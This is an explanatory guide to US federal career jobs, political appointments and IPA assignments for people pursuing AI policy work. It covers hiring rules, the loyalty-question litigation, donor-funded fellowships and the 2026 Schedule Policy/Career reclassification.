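# Career civil service jobs and political appointments in US AI policy

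## How career jobs and political appointments differ

The executive branch of the US federal government employs roughly two million civilians. Nearly all of them hold career jobs, which agencies fill on merit and which continue from one president to the next. About 4,000 people hold political appointments. The White House or an agency's political leadership chooses them, and they normally leave when the president does, or sooner. Both groups include people who work on AI policy, and they often work near each other on the same documents.

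### The types of appointment

Executive branch jobs belong to the competitive service, the excepted service or the Senior Executive Service (SES), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

The competitive service is the ordinary civil service. An agency advertises a job, compares the applicants and hires on merit. New employees serve a probationary period, usually a year, during which they have few appeal rights. After that, the agency needs cause to dismiss them and must give notice and reasons, and they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). Most of these jobs are paid on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, whose highest grade is GS-15.

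The excepted service covers jobs that agencies fill outside the competitive hiring rules, under seven schedules lettered A to G. Many are career jobs, such as those of government lawyers, who are hired under Schedule A. People in these career jobs usually gain appeal rights too, though often after two years rather than one. The recent exception is Schedule Policy/Career, which covers career employees who can be dismissed at will.

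The Senior Executive Service (SES) is the layer of top managers above GS-15. Most of its members are career executives. By law, political appointees can fill no more than a tenth of SES positions across the government.

The most senior political posts are the 1,300 or so that need Senate confirmation: cabinet secretaries, their deputies, most under secretaries and assistant secretaries, and a few White House officials. The president can fill some other posts, mostly in the White House, without Senate confirmation. Noncareer members of the Senior Executive Service rank next, typically as deputy assistant secretaries or senior advisers. Schedule C covers "confidential or policy-determining" political jobs at GS-15 and below, such as policy advisers, speechwriters and personal aides. Schedule G, which President Trump created in July 2025, covers "policy-making or policy-advocating" work. None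 of these appointees has the career employee's right to notice and appeal.

"Special government employee" is a status in ethics law that can apply to people hired in several different ways. It covers people the government brings in, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. They can keep outside jobs, and some conflict-of-interest rules are looser for them than for regular employees. David Sacks became the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in 2025 as a special government employee.

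The pay column below refers to the Executive Schedule, a five-level pay scale for senior officials. In 2026, level IV was about $197,000 and level II about $228,000. The target time for competitive hiring comes from *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026) by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes and oversees federal personnel rules. The other times are rough estimates, and a security clearance can add months to any of them.

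| Type | Who selects | Time to hire | Pay ceiling | Who can dismiss | Normal end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive service | Agency, after open competition | Target: under 80 days | Level IV | Agency, for cause after probation | Resignation or retirement |
| Career excepted service | Agency, under the schedule's own rules | Varies widely | Usually level IV | Agency, usually for cause once appeal rights begin | Resignation, retirement or end of a fixed term |
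| Career SES | Agency board, then an OPM review board | Several months | Level II at most agencies | Agency, for cause; poor performers can drop to GS-15 | Resignation or retirement |
| Senate-confirmed | President, with the Senate's consent | Often six months or more | Levels I to V, by post | President; some commissioners only for cause | End of the administration, or of a fixed term |
| Noncareer SES | Agency head, with White House and OPM approval | Weeks to months | Level II at most agencies | Agency head or White House, at will | End of the administration |
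| Schedule C | Agency head, with White House approval | Weeks to months | Level IV | Agency head or White House, at will | End of the administration |
| Schedule G | Agency head, normally with White House approval | Weeks to months | Depends on the post's pay system | Agency head or White House, at will | End of the administration |
| Special government employee | Agency or White House | Days to weeks | Often unpaid; consultants usually up to the top General Schedule rate | Agency or White House, at will | 130 days' work in a year, unless renewed |

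The ceilings slightly overstate pay on the political side, because Congress has repeatedly frozen the pay that many senior appointees can receive. They may also understate what a technical specialist with scarce skills could earn. In April, OPM (2026) proposed making level I, the top of the scale, the default maximum for jobs that qualify for "critical position" pay.

Schedule G has so far mattered little for AI. The Partnership for Public Service's *Appointments off the books* (2026) found 25 people serving under it in early October 2026, 22 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The first started on August 25, 2025, more than a year before any of them appeared in OPM's public data. Agencies choose what to report, so the true number could be higher.

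The Partnership, a nonprofit that campaigns for a professional civil service, objects mainly to the lack of transparency, because the administration filled these posts without input from Congress and long before the public could comment on a rule. It also points to missing safeguards. Schedule C regulations require OPM to approve each position and bar agencies from detailing the appointee to the White House. Those limits do not yet apply to Schedule G, because OPM proposed a regulation for it only in September 2026. According to Newhouse's *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (2026), OPM responds that the executive order established the category and that OPM issued guidance for it. Someone who gets an offer under Schedule G should treat it as a political appointment for all practical purposes.

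### Where AI policy gets made

*AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, highlights three offices around the president. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises on science, including AI, and relies on political appointees and staff on loan from other employers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agencies' budgets and regulations, and has shaped how the government buys and uses AI. It has a small number of political appointees above several hundred career analysts. The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates security policy between departments and draws its staff largely from other agencies.

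The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Most of the institute's staff are career scientists and engineers. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the export controls on AI chips. Its career licensing and enforcement officers work under Senate-confirmed leaders. The Defense Department has every type of political appointee at the top and a very large number of career civilians and military officers below them. The State Department also has the Foreign Service, a career corps of diplomats with its own personnel system.

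### How agencies screen career applicants

Political appointees now have a lot of influence over career hiring. An executive order of October 2025 told each agency to set up a Strategic Hiring Committee, which must approve the creation or filling of every vacancy. The directors of OMB and OPM issued *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (Vought and Kupor, 2025), which says that each committee should have five to nine members, a non-career chair and a non-career majority, and should not routinely defer to anyone else's recommendation. A department head can also approve a hire directly.

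The order exempts all political posts and the Executive Office of the President, which includes OSTP, OMB and the NSC. It also exempts national security positions, so part of Defense's AI work may fall outside it, depending on what the department agrees with OPM.

For everyone else, OPM's February 2026 guidance lays out the steps. The applicant sends a two-page résumé. Before drawing up the list of candidates, the agency must run at least one validated assessment, such as a technical test, a structured interview or a writing sample, and it normally cannot rank applicants by their self-ratings. An agency leader or a stand-in should then hold an "executive interview" to check the candidate's fit, commitment to public service and alignment with the agency's values. The hiring committee reviews the whole file before the agency makes a tentative offer. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources* includes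 a competency model for AI work, which is a useful guide to the skills an agency is likely to test.

That file can include answers to four short essay questions, which the administration introduced in May 2025 for jobs at GS-5 and above. One asked how the applicant would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities in this role", and told applicants to pick one or two orders or initiatives significant to them. In June, OPM softened its position with a memo warning managers not to use the essays as an ideological test, according to Government Executive's *OPM deemphasizes 'favorite EO' essay following legal challenge* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* quotes the memo's instruction that answers are "not scored or rated" and should serve as a kind of cover letter.

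The question still stayed on the forms. In spring 2026, OPM (2026) told agencies that they had to include the essays in most announcements from GS-5 to GS-15 but could not reject anyone for leaving them blank. This protected applicants less than it might seem to, because unscored answers still went to a committee with a political majority. More than 70,000 postings had carried the question by September, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the unions that sued.

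Those unions won a nationwide pause on the question on September 11, 2026, in *AFGE v. Kupor*. Judge George O'Toole, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, found them likely to show that the government has no legitimate interest in asking applicants about their political beliefs, according to FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications* (2026). O'Toole also concluded he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, Wagner reported in *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications* (2026). A week later, OPM told agencies to ignore those answers, according to the lead plaintiff, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE).

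OPM had issued a replacement question by September 25. Wagner, in *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers* (2026), described it as focusing less on personal politics and more on the ability to follow instructions. The original question is paused until the court orders otherwise, so it could return.

### How far party ties follow an applicant

80,000 Hours warns that past association with one party, including donations, effectively limits a person to that party for many roles and may exclude them from political appointments while the other party holds the White House.

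Dean Ball, a senior policy advisor on AI at OSTP in 2025, described the vetting for political posts in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. The Presidential Personnel Office asks questions to establish loyalty, as Ball says it does in every administration. This time it also wanted to know whether candidates could predict the president's position on an issue they had never discussed with him, and argue convincingly for their prediction.

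Unlike with political appointments, the law bars agencies from discriminating over political affiliation when they fill career posts, and a donation to a candidate has no bearing on merit. In practice this protection has weakened. Federal campaign donations above $200 are public, appointees approve the hires, and "alignment with agency values" is vague enough that it could hide a political judgment. The OPM guidance tells agencies to hire without regard to race, sex, color, religion or national origin. That list omits political affiliation, but the same document requires agencies to follow the merit system principles, which do cover it.

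Still, O'Toole recognized an injury in having to answer a question about one's politics, which is less serious than losing a career job over a donation. The 80,000 Hours warning almost always applies to political posts, but the size of the risk for career posts is unknown. People who might later want an appointment therefore have much more reason to think twice before donating than people set on a technical career job.

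### Access, range and depth

80,000 Hours says political appointments generally have more impact than civil service jobs because appointees set direction while career staff implement existing rules. Ball's time at OSTP is a good test of this claim because he was lead author of the AI Action Plan, the July 2025 White House strategy with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies.

The interview's host introduces Ball by job title, but neither of them names the type of appointment. The loyalty vetting suggests a political post, but OSTP also takes people on loan and as special government employees, so the legal category is uncertain.

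OSTP controls no budget and cannot order an agency to do anything. Ball's influence came from what officials call "holding the pen." He wrote the draft and decided between agencies when their comments conflicted. He also designed the review so that each agency received only the objectives that touched its work, which meant roughly 20 to 40 small consultations ran at once. White House offices saw the full text about a month ahead, and agencies got it at the very last minute. Ball said he wanted to avoid leaks, delays, and comments from "some random career staffer" with 30 years in the job. A career expert could therefore correct the lines about their own agency but had almost no chance to contest the strategy.

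Career staff had their own leverage, mostly through information and time. Ball complains of memos that arrived with a two-hour deadline and no background, and calls this the "deep state" at work. Agencies could also have ignored the plan, because it recommended actions but required none. The text was about three-quarters final by late April, and Ball spent much of the next two and a half months visiting agencies and winning over their leaders. He then left, partly because carrying out the plan required people with established relationships inside the agencies, and knowing how AI models work was little help in getting an intelligence agency to act.

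Ball took part in the project, is proud of it, and supports the administration, and his account includes no response from the career officials he describes. It is still persuasive about how the process worked, partly because he concedes so much about what he could not do. The appointee had far more say over what the plan contained, but much of what happened afterward depended on people who knew the agencies from the inside, many of them career staff.

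Political appointees work across more subjects, while career staff can study one in more depth. Ball covered chips, energy, defense, science and data centers within a few months, and had done most of the research before taking the job. He found the White House a poor place to develop new ideas, since its chief of staff can look only about ten days ahead. A career scientist at Commerce can spend years on one method of testing models, but will probably never attend meetings on most of the other subjects.

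How career jobs compare with political appointments depends a good deal on the seniority of the career job. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior one takes so long. An employee must currently serve 52 weeks in a grade before moving up, according to OPM's *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026), which proposes abolishing that wait. Someone who starts at GS-9, a common grade for people with a master's degree, therefore needs at least five years to get the five promotions that usually lead to GS-15. Outside applicants can enter at any grade they qualify for, which favors building expertise elsewhere and joining at a senior grade.

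It is harder to say what sort of expertise is involved. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, compared 17 Biden-era and nine Trump-era members of the Chief AI Officers Council, which brings together the officials responsible for AI at each agency. It found that the Biden council had a wide mix of policy, science, health, budget and legal backgrounds, while the Trump council was weighted toward cybersecurity, data and running large IT systems. By the study's count, 89 percent of the Trump members came from a previous government job, compared with 19 percent of the Biden members.

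The second finding is shaky. The researchers coded Biden members by their last role before joining the council and Trump members by their current role. Members of a federal council are federal officials, so coding Trump members this way almost automatically raises the government share. The 19 percent figure also matches three people out of 16, not any number out of 17. The study doesn't separate career officials from appointees either, and its lists range from agency technologists to secretaries of state. The shift toward operational backgrounds seems more believable because it fits the administration's emphasis on getting AI into use quickly. But one of the groups compared has only nine people, so the shift is weak evidence that experience running systems has become more valuable relative to experience writing policy.

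Career jobs offer more continuity than political appointments. An appointee's job ends with the administration at the latest, and many appointees leave earlier. *Trump is staffing up agencies with political appointees* (Newhouse, 2026) reports high turnover even among appointees who didn't need Senate confirmation.

### Speech, campaigning and later jobs

Both routes restrict what a person can say. In government, Ball could no longer post a half-formed idea online and revise it after criticism. The official substitute was a formal request for public comment, which drew more than 10,000 responses. He offered his own views on Commerce's export rules only after he left.

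Career employees can generally speak as private citizens on public questions, as long as they do not disclose protected information or seriously disrupt the agency's work. Appointees in policy jobs have less freedom to do so, because an administration can lawfully dismiss them over their political views. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, which the Office of Special Counsel enforces, also excludes positions of a policy-making or confidential character.

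The Hatch Act restricts federal employees' partisan political activity. Most employees, whether career staff or Schedule C appointees, may volunteer for a campaign, give money and attend rallies in their own time. They may not do any of this on duty or in a federal building, use their position to influence an election, solicit political donations or run in a partisan election. Career SES members and staff of the NSC, the FBI and most intelligence agencies face stricter rules. They can donate and voice opinions but cannot work for a partisan campaign, even off duty. Senate-confirmed officials who set national policy, and some White House staff, may take part in politics during working hours if the Treasury does not pay for it. The Act covers special government employees only while they are on government business.

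The same criminal statute restricts career and political staff after they leave government, and the restrictions depend mostly on what they did and how senior they were. Former staff may never represent an outside party before the government on a specific contract, case or similar matter that they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year. Senior officials, roughly those on SES-level pay and above, also cannot lobby their old department for one year, or two years for cabinet members and a few others. In all these cases, former staff may still work for an AI company, but the law limits their contact with the government on its behalf.

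Presidents have often required political appointees to sign an ethics pledge that lengthens these periods. Trump revoked Biden's version in January 2025, but a later president can bring one back for new appointees.

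## Working in government on loan from another employer

Some people who work on AI in federal agencies are on loan from a university, a nonprofit or a state government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. They remain employees of that organization and hold neither a career job nor a political appointment. Officials often call both the arrangement and the person "an IPA".

Few agencies borrow many staff from other employers. For *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, chose four agencies that it expected to do so frequently, including the Defense and Energy departments. Each took on fewer than 100 people a year this way between fiscal years 2016 and 2020. Officials said many program offices didn't know the option existed, so a candidate may have to explain it to the manager they hope to work for.

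### Who can take part

Only certain kinds of home employer qualify. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) lists state, local and tribal governments, colleges and universities, and federally funded research and development centers, which are research institutes that work mainly for the government. It also lists associations of state or local governments, and nonprofits whose main functions include offering research, advice or similar services to governments or universities.

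A nonprofit needs certification from a federal agency, which checks its articles of incorporation, its bylaws and its tax status. Other agencies can then rely on that certification. GAO found that the Agriculture Department's list alone had more than 1,000 approved organizations.

AI companies are not eligible to lend staff because they are businesses. Someone at OpenAI or Google who wants to go on loan would first have to move to an eligible employer.

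The person must also have worked for the home employer for at least 90 days in a career position. This excludes graduate students on research or teaching assistantships, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the current guidance for agencies. It also excludes elected officials and state employees on temporary contracts. The 90-day requirement is short enough that a nonprofit could hire someone in order to lend them to the federal government.

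### Setting up the assignment

The agency's managers are supposed to start the process, and the assignment has to benefit both organizations. GAO found that agencies mostly filled these posts through existing collaborations and professional contacts rather than advertisements, so knowing the right program manager matters more than watching job boards. The agency then checks the candidate's qualifications, background and finances, much as it would for a permanent employee.

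Before work begins, the agency, the home employer and the individual sign a written agreement. It covers the duties, goals and dates, who supervises the person, who pays for what, and which conflict-of-interest laws apply. OPM does not need to approve it.

The U.S. Code allows two forms of assignment. On a detail, the person stays on the home employer's payroll, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. On a temporary appointment, the person becomes a federal employee for the term, and the agency pays them on the federal scale. Appointees don't join the federal retirement system, and they can join federal health insurance only if they lose their existing coverage. All four agencies in GAO's audit used only details. A detail is usually better for a well-paid researcher because the federal pay scale doesn't cap their salary.

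An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must go back to the home employer for at least 12 months before another assignment. A gap of 60 days or less does not count as a break in the four years. Assignments can be part-time or intermittent. One academic at the Energy Department worked around the university calendar, and the department paid part of the salary during term and all of it in the summer.

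### A worked example of the pay

Suppose that a computer scientist earns $240,000 at a university, which spends another $60,000 a year on benefits. These figures are invented. The Energy Department's goal, as GAO reported it, was for the home employer to cover at least 15 percent of salary and benefits. At exactly 15 percent, the split would be:

| Invented example | Total | Agency pays | University pays |
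|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $240,000 | $204,000 | $36,000 |
| Benefits | $60,000 | $51,000 | $9,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $255,000 | $45,000 |

The researcher still receives the full $240,000. A GS-15 job in 2026 pays at most about $197,000, so moving to one would cost them about $43,000 a year. Even the agency's share is above that ceiling, which is allowed because the agency is reimbursing an employer and not setting a federal salary.

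Agencies often pay more than 85 percent of the cost of borrowing an employee. GAO found that they most often reimbursed all or most of the salary, benefits and travel. NASA tried to make home employers pay at least 10 percent, but dropped the rule in 2010 because most of the universities it worked with couldn't afford it.

Some agencies also limit the salary they will reimburse. At the time of the audit, the Army and the Energy Department reimbursed up to level I of the Executive Schedule unless someone approved more. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, had a limit of level III but sometimes made exceptions. The researcher in the example earns more than the level III salary, so DARPA would have to make an exception or ask the university to cover the difference.

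If a state employee takes a detail to an established federal position that pays more than their home job, the federal agency must pay the difference.

### What authority the person has

A person on loan can lead a project, assign work and set deadlines. Under guidance that OPM clarified in July 2022, they cannot rate federal employees' performance, discipline them or give them awards.

Detailees can still have a lot of influence. GAO describes a detailee who managed AI research programs at DARPA, where officials credited one project with major advances in voice recognition.

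The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds about a quarter of federally supported basic research at US universities, gave people on loan more power than OPM allows. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that people on loan held 27 of NSF's 279 supervisory posts in October 2024. The 27 supervisors included six of the eight assistant directors, who lead NSF's scientific directorates. In total, the 27 had 197 direct reports and 827 indirect ones.

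That September, OPM had told NSF that it could not use non-federal employees as supervisors. NSF then posted two more supervisory jobs open to them.

In a May 2025 staff memo, *Workforce Restructuring Actions*, NSF said it would move people on loan out of Senior Executive Service posts within 30 days and into new executive-level roles. They would keep responsibility for programs but no longer supervise federal employees. Someone going on loan today should expect to run programs but not manage federal staff.

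### Which ethics rules apply

People on loan face most of the same ethics laws as other federal staff, even if they never receive a federal paycheck. In 2006, the Office of Government Ethics amended its conduct standards to make clear that all of the standards apply to detailees (Cusick 2006, *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*).

The most important rule for a researcher is that it is a crime to work on government matters that affect their own finances or those of their home employer. A professor on loan to NSF, for example, could not help decide whether their own university gets a grant. Researchers on loan also can't represent anyone else before the government. Another law generally bars outside payments for government work, but the Act lets the home employer keep paying their salary. Depending on the post, they may have to file a public or confidential financial disclosure.

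The Hatch Act's limits on political activity also apply, as do the restrictions on contacting the government after leaving. Energy Department officials told GAO that some candidates had turned down assignments because of the contact restrictions.

### The dispute over outside funding

These rules cover the home employer's financial interests, but they don't automatically cover those of the employer's donors. Much of the controversy over the IPA is about this gap.

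In March 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, had indirectly paid staff at OSTP, the White House science office. Winters (2022), a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that Schmidt, who was heavily invested in AI companies, already had significant influence on AI policy and that the payments added to it. OSTP's general counsel at the time, Rachel Wallace, later filed a whistleblower complaint, according to *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a critical investigation the Tech Transparency Project published in December 2022.

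Schmidt Futures is legally a for-profit company, so it could not lend staff itself. It gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that places fellows in agencies. In a letter to OSTP, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley (2023) cited a later Politico report that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden officials this way. He also listed Schmidt's reported investments, including one in a defense contractor that focuses on AI, and asked for the names of everyone at OSTP on an IPA assignment.

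In its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), Schmidt Futures rejected the charge of undue influence. It said that it was one of 20 contributors to a fund run by a neutral party, that it had no control over appointments or policies, and that OSTP made all its own decisions. It added that for more than 25 years the government had used pooled philanthropic money to staff science offices.

One email makes the arm's-length account harder to accept because it ties a particular donor to a particular person. According to Grassley's letter, an OSTP official wrote in August 2021 that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former Biden adviser who was about to join OSTP. But the email also suggests that officials chose Aidinoff and then looked for the money, rather than the donor choosing him.

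The Tech Transparency Project shows that many fellows worked in areas where Schmidt had investments, but it doesn't identify a decision that anyone changed to benefit him. The evidence supports concern about a conflict of interest but doesn't establish that Schmidt controlled policy.

It is also uncertain how many of these people were on IPA assignments. A fellowship program selects and funds people, while the IPA is one of several legal ways to place them in an agency. The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows from the Federation of American Scientists, but the federation said it used the IPA alongside other mechanisms. One fellow worked on AI and immigration policy at US Citizenship and Immigration Services under an unspecified arrangement. Aidinoff reportedly spent six weeks on a fellowship before becoming acting chief of staff, and the legal basis for those weeks is unclear.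 The DARPA program manager was definitely on an IPA detail.

In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, also a Republican, asked whether agencies were using the IPA to bring in "Big Tech AI employees", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. His evidence was that agencies had completed more than 100 actions on AI after hiring only 150 people. This is weak evidence, since existing staff could have done much of the work and the rules exclude technology companies' employees. Cruz also cited a report that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was paying for fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. That is closer to how the IPA works, because a donor can fund an eligible nonprofit.

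Cruz and Grassley's strongest complaint is about secrecy. GAO found that OPM's records undercounted people on loan, and OPM disagreed with GAO's recommendation to collect complete data. Without good records, outsiders can't tell how many AI staff have private funding. Anyone considering a donor-funded assignment should find out where the money comes from and tell the agency's ethics lawyers before signing.

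### Cuts at the National Science Foundation

NSF has long relied on academics on loan, whom it calls rotators, to help set funding priorities and evaluate proposals. It had about 300 non-federal staff in October 2024. In April 2025, a travel freeze was threatening to drive some of them away, according to *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* (Harvey and Hiar, 2025).

The May 2025 memo went much further. NSF planned to cut its temporary staff from 368 to about 70 and said it did not intend to extend or renew assignments past their end dates. The 368 included some temporary federal employees as well as people on loan. In April 2026, Physics Today described "a major reduction in the use of rotators."

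NSF said it would keep temporary posts in five fields, including AI, and planned to fill them with people already on loan where it could. AI researchers on loan therefore had a better chance than most of staying, but newcomers had far fewer openings. According to the memo, the cuts were necessary to carry out the administration's guidance on shrinking the federal workforce and reducing spending. As of June 2026, the government-wide regulation still allowed two-year assignments with two-year extensions.

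### How an assignment ends

The agency or the home employer can end an assignment at any time. They should give 30 days' notice and reasons "where possible". Career employees who have finished probation have much stronger protection. The assignment also ends automatically if the person resigns from or loses their job with the home employer. In GAO's sample, some assignments ended because the agency no longer needed them and others because the person had left the home employer. None ended over performance or misconduct.

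OPM tells agencies that the agreement should let the person return to their old job, or to one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. The regulation guarantees this only to federal employees who go out on loan, so everyone else should get the promise in writing. The promise is worth most to a tenured professor and least to someone whose nonprofit job depends on a single grant. Anyone who accepts relocation money may have to repay it if they leave before completing a year or the whole assignment, whichever is shorter.

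An assignment gives no right to a permanent federal job. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent appointments to people on loan and says the program is not a way to change careers. Someone who wants to stay should plan to apply for a federal job separately.

For people at AI companies, a fixed-term federal appointment is a more realistic way into government. OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms at advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Members work directly for an agency, so they don't need an eligible home employer. Partner companies can also give experienced managers leave to take part. The work is mainly building and running technology, so it suits engineers better than people who want to write policy. Members who resign from their company can keep their federal post, but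 they have a job to return to only if the company has agreed to hold one for them.

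## From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career: how protected a career job is

On June 3, 2026, President Trump moved the jobs of about 8,000 career employees into Schedule Policy/Career, which removed their usual protection against dismissal without cause. These employees make up well under one percent of the federal civilian workforce, but most are senior, and some work in offices that shape AI policy.

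### How the schedule came about

Trump created the first version, Schedule F, by executive order on October 21, 2020, two weeks before the presidential election. OMB drew up a list of jobs to move into it, but few other agencies did. President Biden revoked the order on January 22, 2021, as FEDweek recounts.

In April 2024, OPM issued a rule to make Schedule F harder to revive. It let employees appeal to the MSPB if an agency moved them into such a schedule against their will. It also limited the legal category behind Schedule F to political appointees.

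Trump reinstated his order on January 20, 2025, and renamed Schedule F as Schedule Policy/Career. OPM then had to replace the 2024 rule, which meant publishing a proposal and taking public comments. It received 40,500 comments, 94 percent of them opposed, according to its final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (February 2026). Commenters are not a representative sample, so that percentage is a poor guide to public opinion. The 2024 rule seems to have given career staff more time, as the new rule took effect only on March 9, 2026.

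The final rule removed the 2024 protections but did not itself move any employees into Schedule Policy/Career. Executive Order 14410 moved them on June 3, with an appendix of more than 200 pages listing the affected jobs. OPM's director told agencies that employees in those jobs had changed status on the day Trump signed the order, and that agencies had seven days from then to notify them (Kupor (2026), in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*).

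### The legal mechanism

Federal law gives most career employees notice and appeal rights, but it excludes jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". The main legal dispute is whether that phrase can cover career staff or only political appointees, such as those in Schedule C.

OPM argues that it can. Congress wrote the exclusion into the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 and kept it in 1990, when it extended appeal rights to most other excepted service employees. The exclusion's wording doesn't mention political appointment. OPM also cites *Leonard v. Douglas*, a 1963 case in which an employee was removed from a policy-making job because his superiors did not think he was suited to advancing their policies. A federal appeals court upheld the removal. That decision predates the current law, so it supports OPM's account of history more than its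 reading of the statute.

Opponents respond that this reading is far too broad. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order and OPM's instructions cover more jobs than past administrations did, including jobs that involve "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" proposed regulations and other non-public policy proposals. Almost anyone who helps draft federal AI policy does this kind of work. The final rule does not define the phrase.

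The law also lets the president exempt jobs from the competitive service only when "necessary" for "conditions of good administration". In *NTEU v. Horner*, a federal appeals court rejected an earlier reclassification because OPM hadn't backed up its reasons. This may explain why the final rule shifted responsibility for moving jobs from OPM to the president. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by agencies, but the president is not an agency under that law.

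### What a reclassified employee loses and keeps

The table compares an ordinary career employee who has finished probation with one in Schedule Policy/Career.

| | Ordinary career employee | Schedule Policy/Career employee |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of dismissal and a chance to reply | Yes | No |
| Right to see the agency's evidence | Yes | No |
| Appeal to the MSPB | Yes | No |
| Who reviews complaints of retaliation | Office of Special Counsel | The agency's own general counsel |
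| Hiring on merit | Yes | Yes |
| Competitive status | Yes, in the competitive service | Kept by those who already had it |

Competitive status lets someone apply for other competitive service jobs without competing against the general public, which gives a reclassified employee a way back to a protected job. These employees also keep student loan repayments and retention bonuses under existing agreements, and the June order tells agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for them. They can still get severance pay, unless the agency gives them written notice that it is dismissing them for misconduct or poor performance.

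Defense One's *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026) reports that whistleblower complaints under Schedule Policy/Career now go to the agency's general counsel instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that the schedule does not interfere with whistleblower protections, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*. Agencies must adopt internal policies against retaliation, but a general counsel works for the agency's leaders, who may be the people the complaint is about.

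The June order removed the requirement that new appointees to the schedule serve a trial period, the excepted service's version of probation. Some older guidance is therefore out of date, including what the Congressional Research Service wrote about trial periods in March 2026. The change makes little difference to job security, because the agency can dismiss these employees at will at any time.

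### Which jobs moved

*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) has the best independent count, more than 4,800 listed positions in 54 major agencies. Bednar, a law professor, built the dataset for it from the appendix. The figure of 8,000 employees comes from Kupor, who also said that 97 percent of the positions were at GS-15 or above. Outsiders can't check either figure, because the appendix doesn't give grades or show how many people hold each position.

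Defense, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce have the most listed positions, but the share of an agency's jobs that are listed matters more to someone choosing where to work. Agriculture has 81 listed positions and more than 74,000 employees, while OMB has 137 listed positions and 518 employees. Most of the GS-13 and GS-14 staff who lost protection work at OMB, so even mid-level analysts there may lack protection.

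The administration originally estimated that it would move 50,000 employees. In June, an official said the president wanted to focus on the most senior policy officials and had no plans to add more job titles, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. But reports of further conversions followed in August. Bednar had expected something like this. He thinks the administration started with a small group, mostly supervisors, because moving them is the easiest to defend in court, and that a win would make it easier to move others later.

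### AI jobs in the appendix

No job title at NIST, the Bureau of Industry and Security, OMB or the State Department mentions AI in the full list, which appears in the Federal Register's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026). The White House science office, OSTP, isn't listed at all. Several listed jobs could still involve AI:

| Office | Closest listed jobs |
|---|---|
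| NIST, which houses CAISI | Four position descriptions for senior or supervisory policy advisers |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Twelve for export policy analysts, including senior and supervisory ones, and a director of technology |
| OMB | 25 for policy analysts and 13 for program examiners, plus information technology and cybersecurity specialists |
| State Department | Four for supervisors in the cyberspace and digital policy bureau, and one in the emerging threats bureau |

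The appendix mentions AI in a few other places. It lists the chief data and AI officers of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Defense Department's school system, and the director of the Defense Logistics Agency's digital and AI office. It also lists a "special projects lead" in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

Job titles are an imperfect guide to who is affected. A senior policy adviser at NIST might work on AI full time or not at all, and not everyone in an agency who holds a listed title is covered, because coverage depends on the position description number. Still, the list suggests that a scientist who tests models at CAISI is much less likely to be affected than a policy adviser there or an export policy analyst working on chip controls.

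### The case for at-will career jobs

The administration's main argument is that an elected president has to rely on career officials to carry out the program voters chose, and officials who resist it are accountable to nobody. *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (Federal Register, 2025), the proposed version of the rule, concedes that most federal employees do their jobs faithfully but calls it "well documented" that many pursue their own political preferences. Dean Ball's complaints about late memos at OSTP are a mild example of the behavior that worries the administration. Resistance is hard to prove, though, because a late memo may also reflect overwork or poor coordination.

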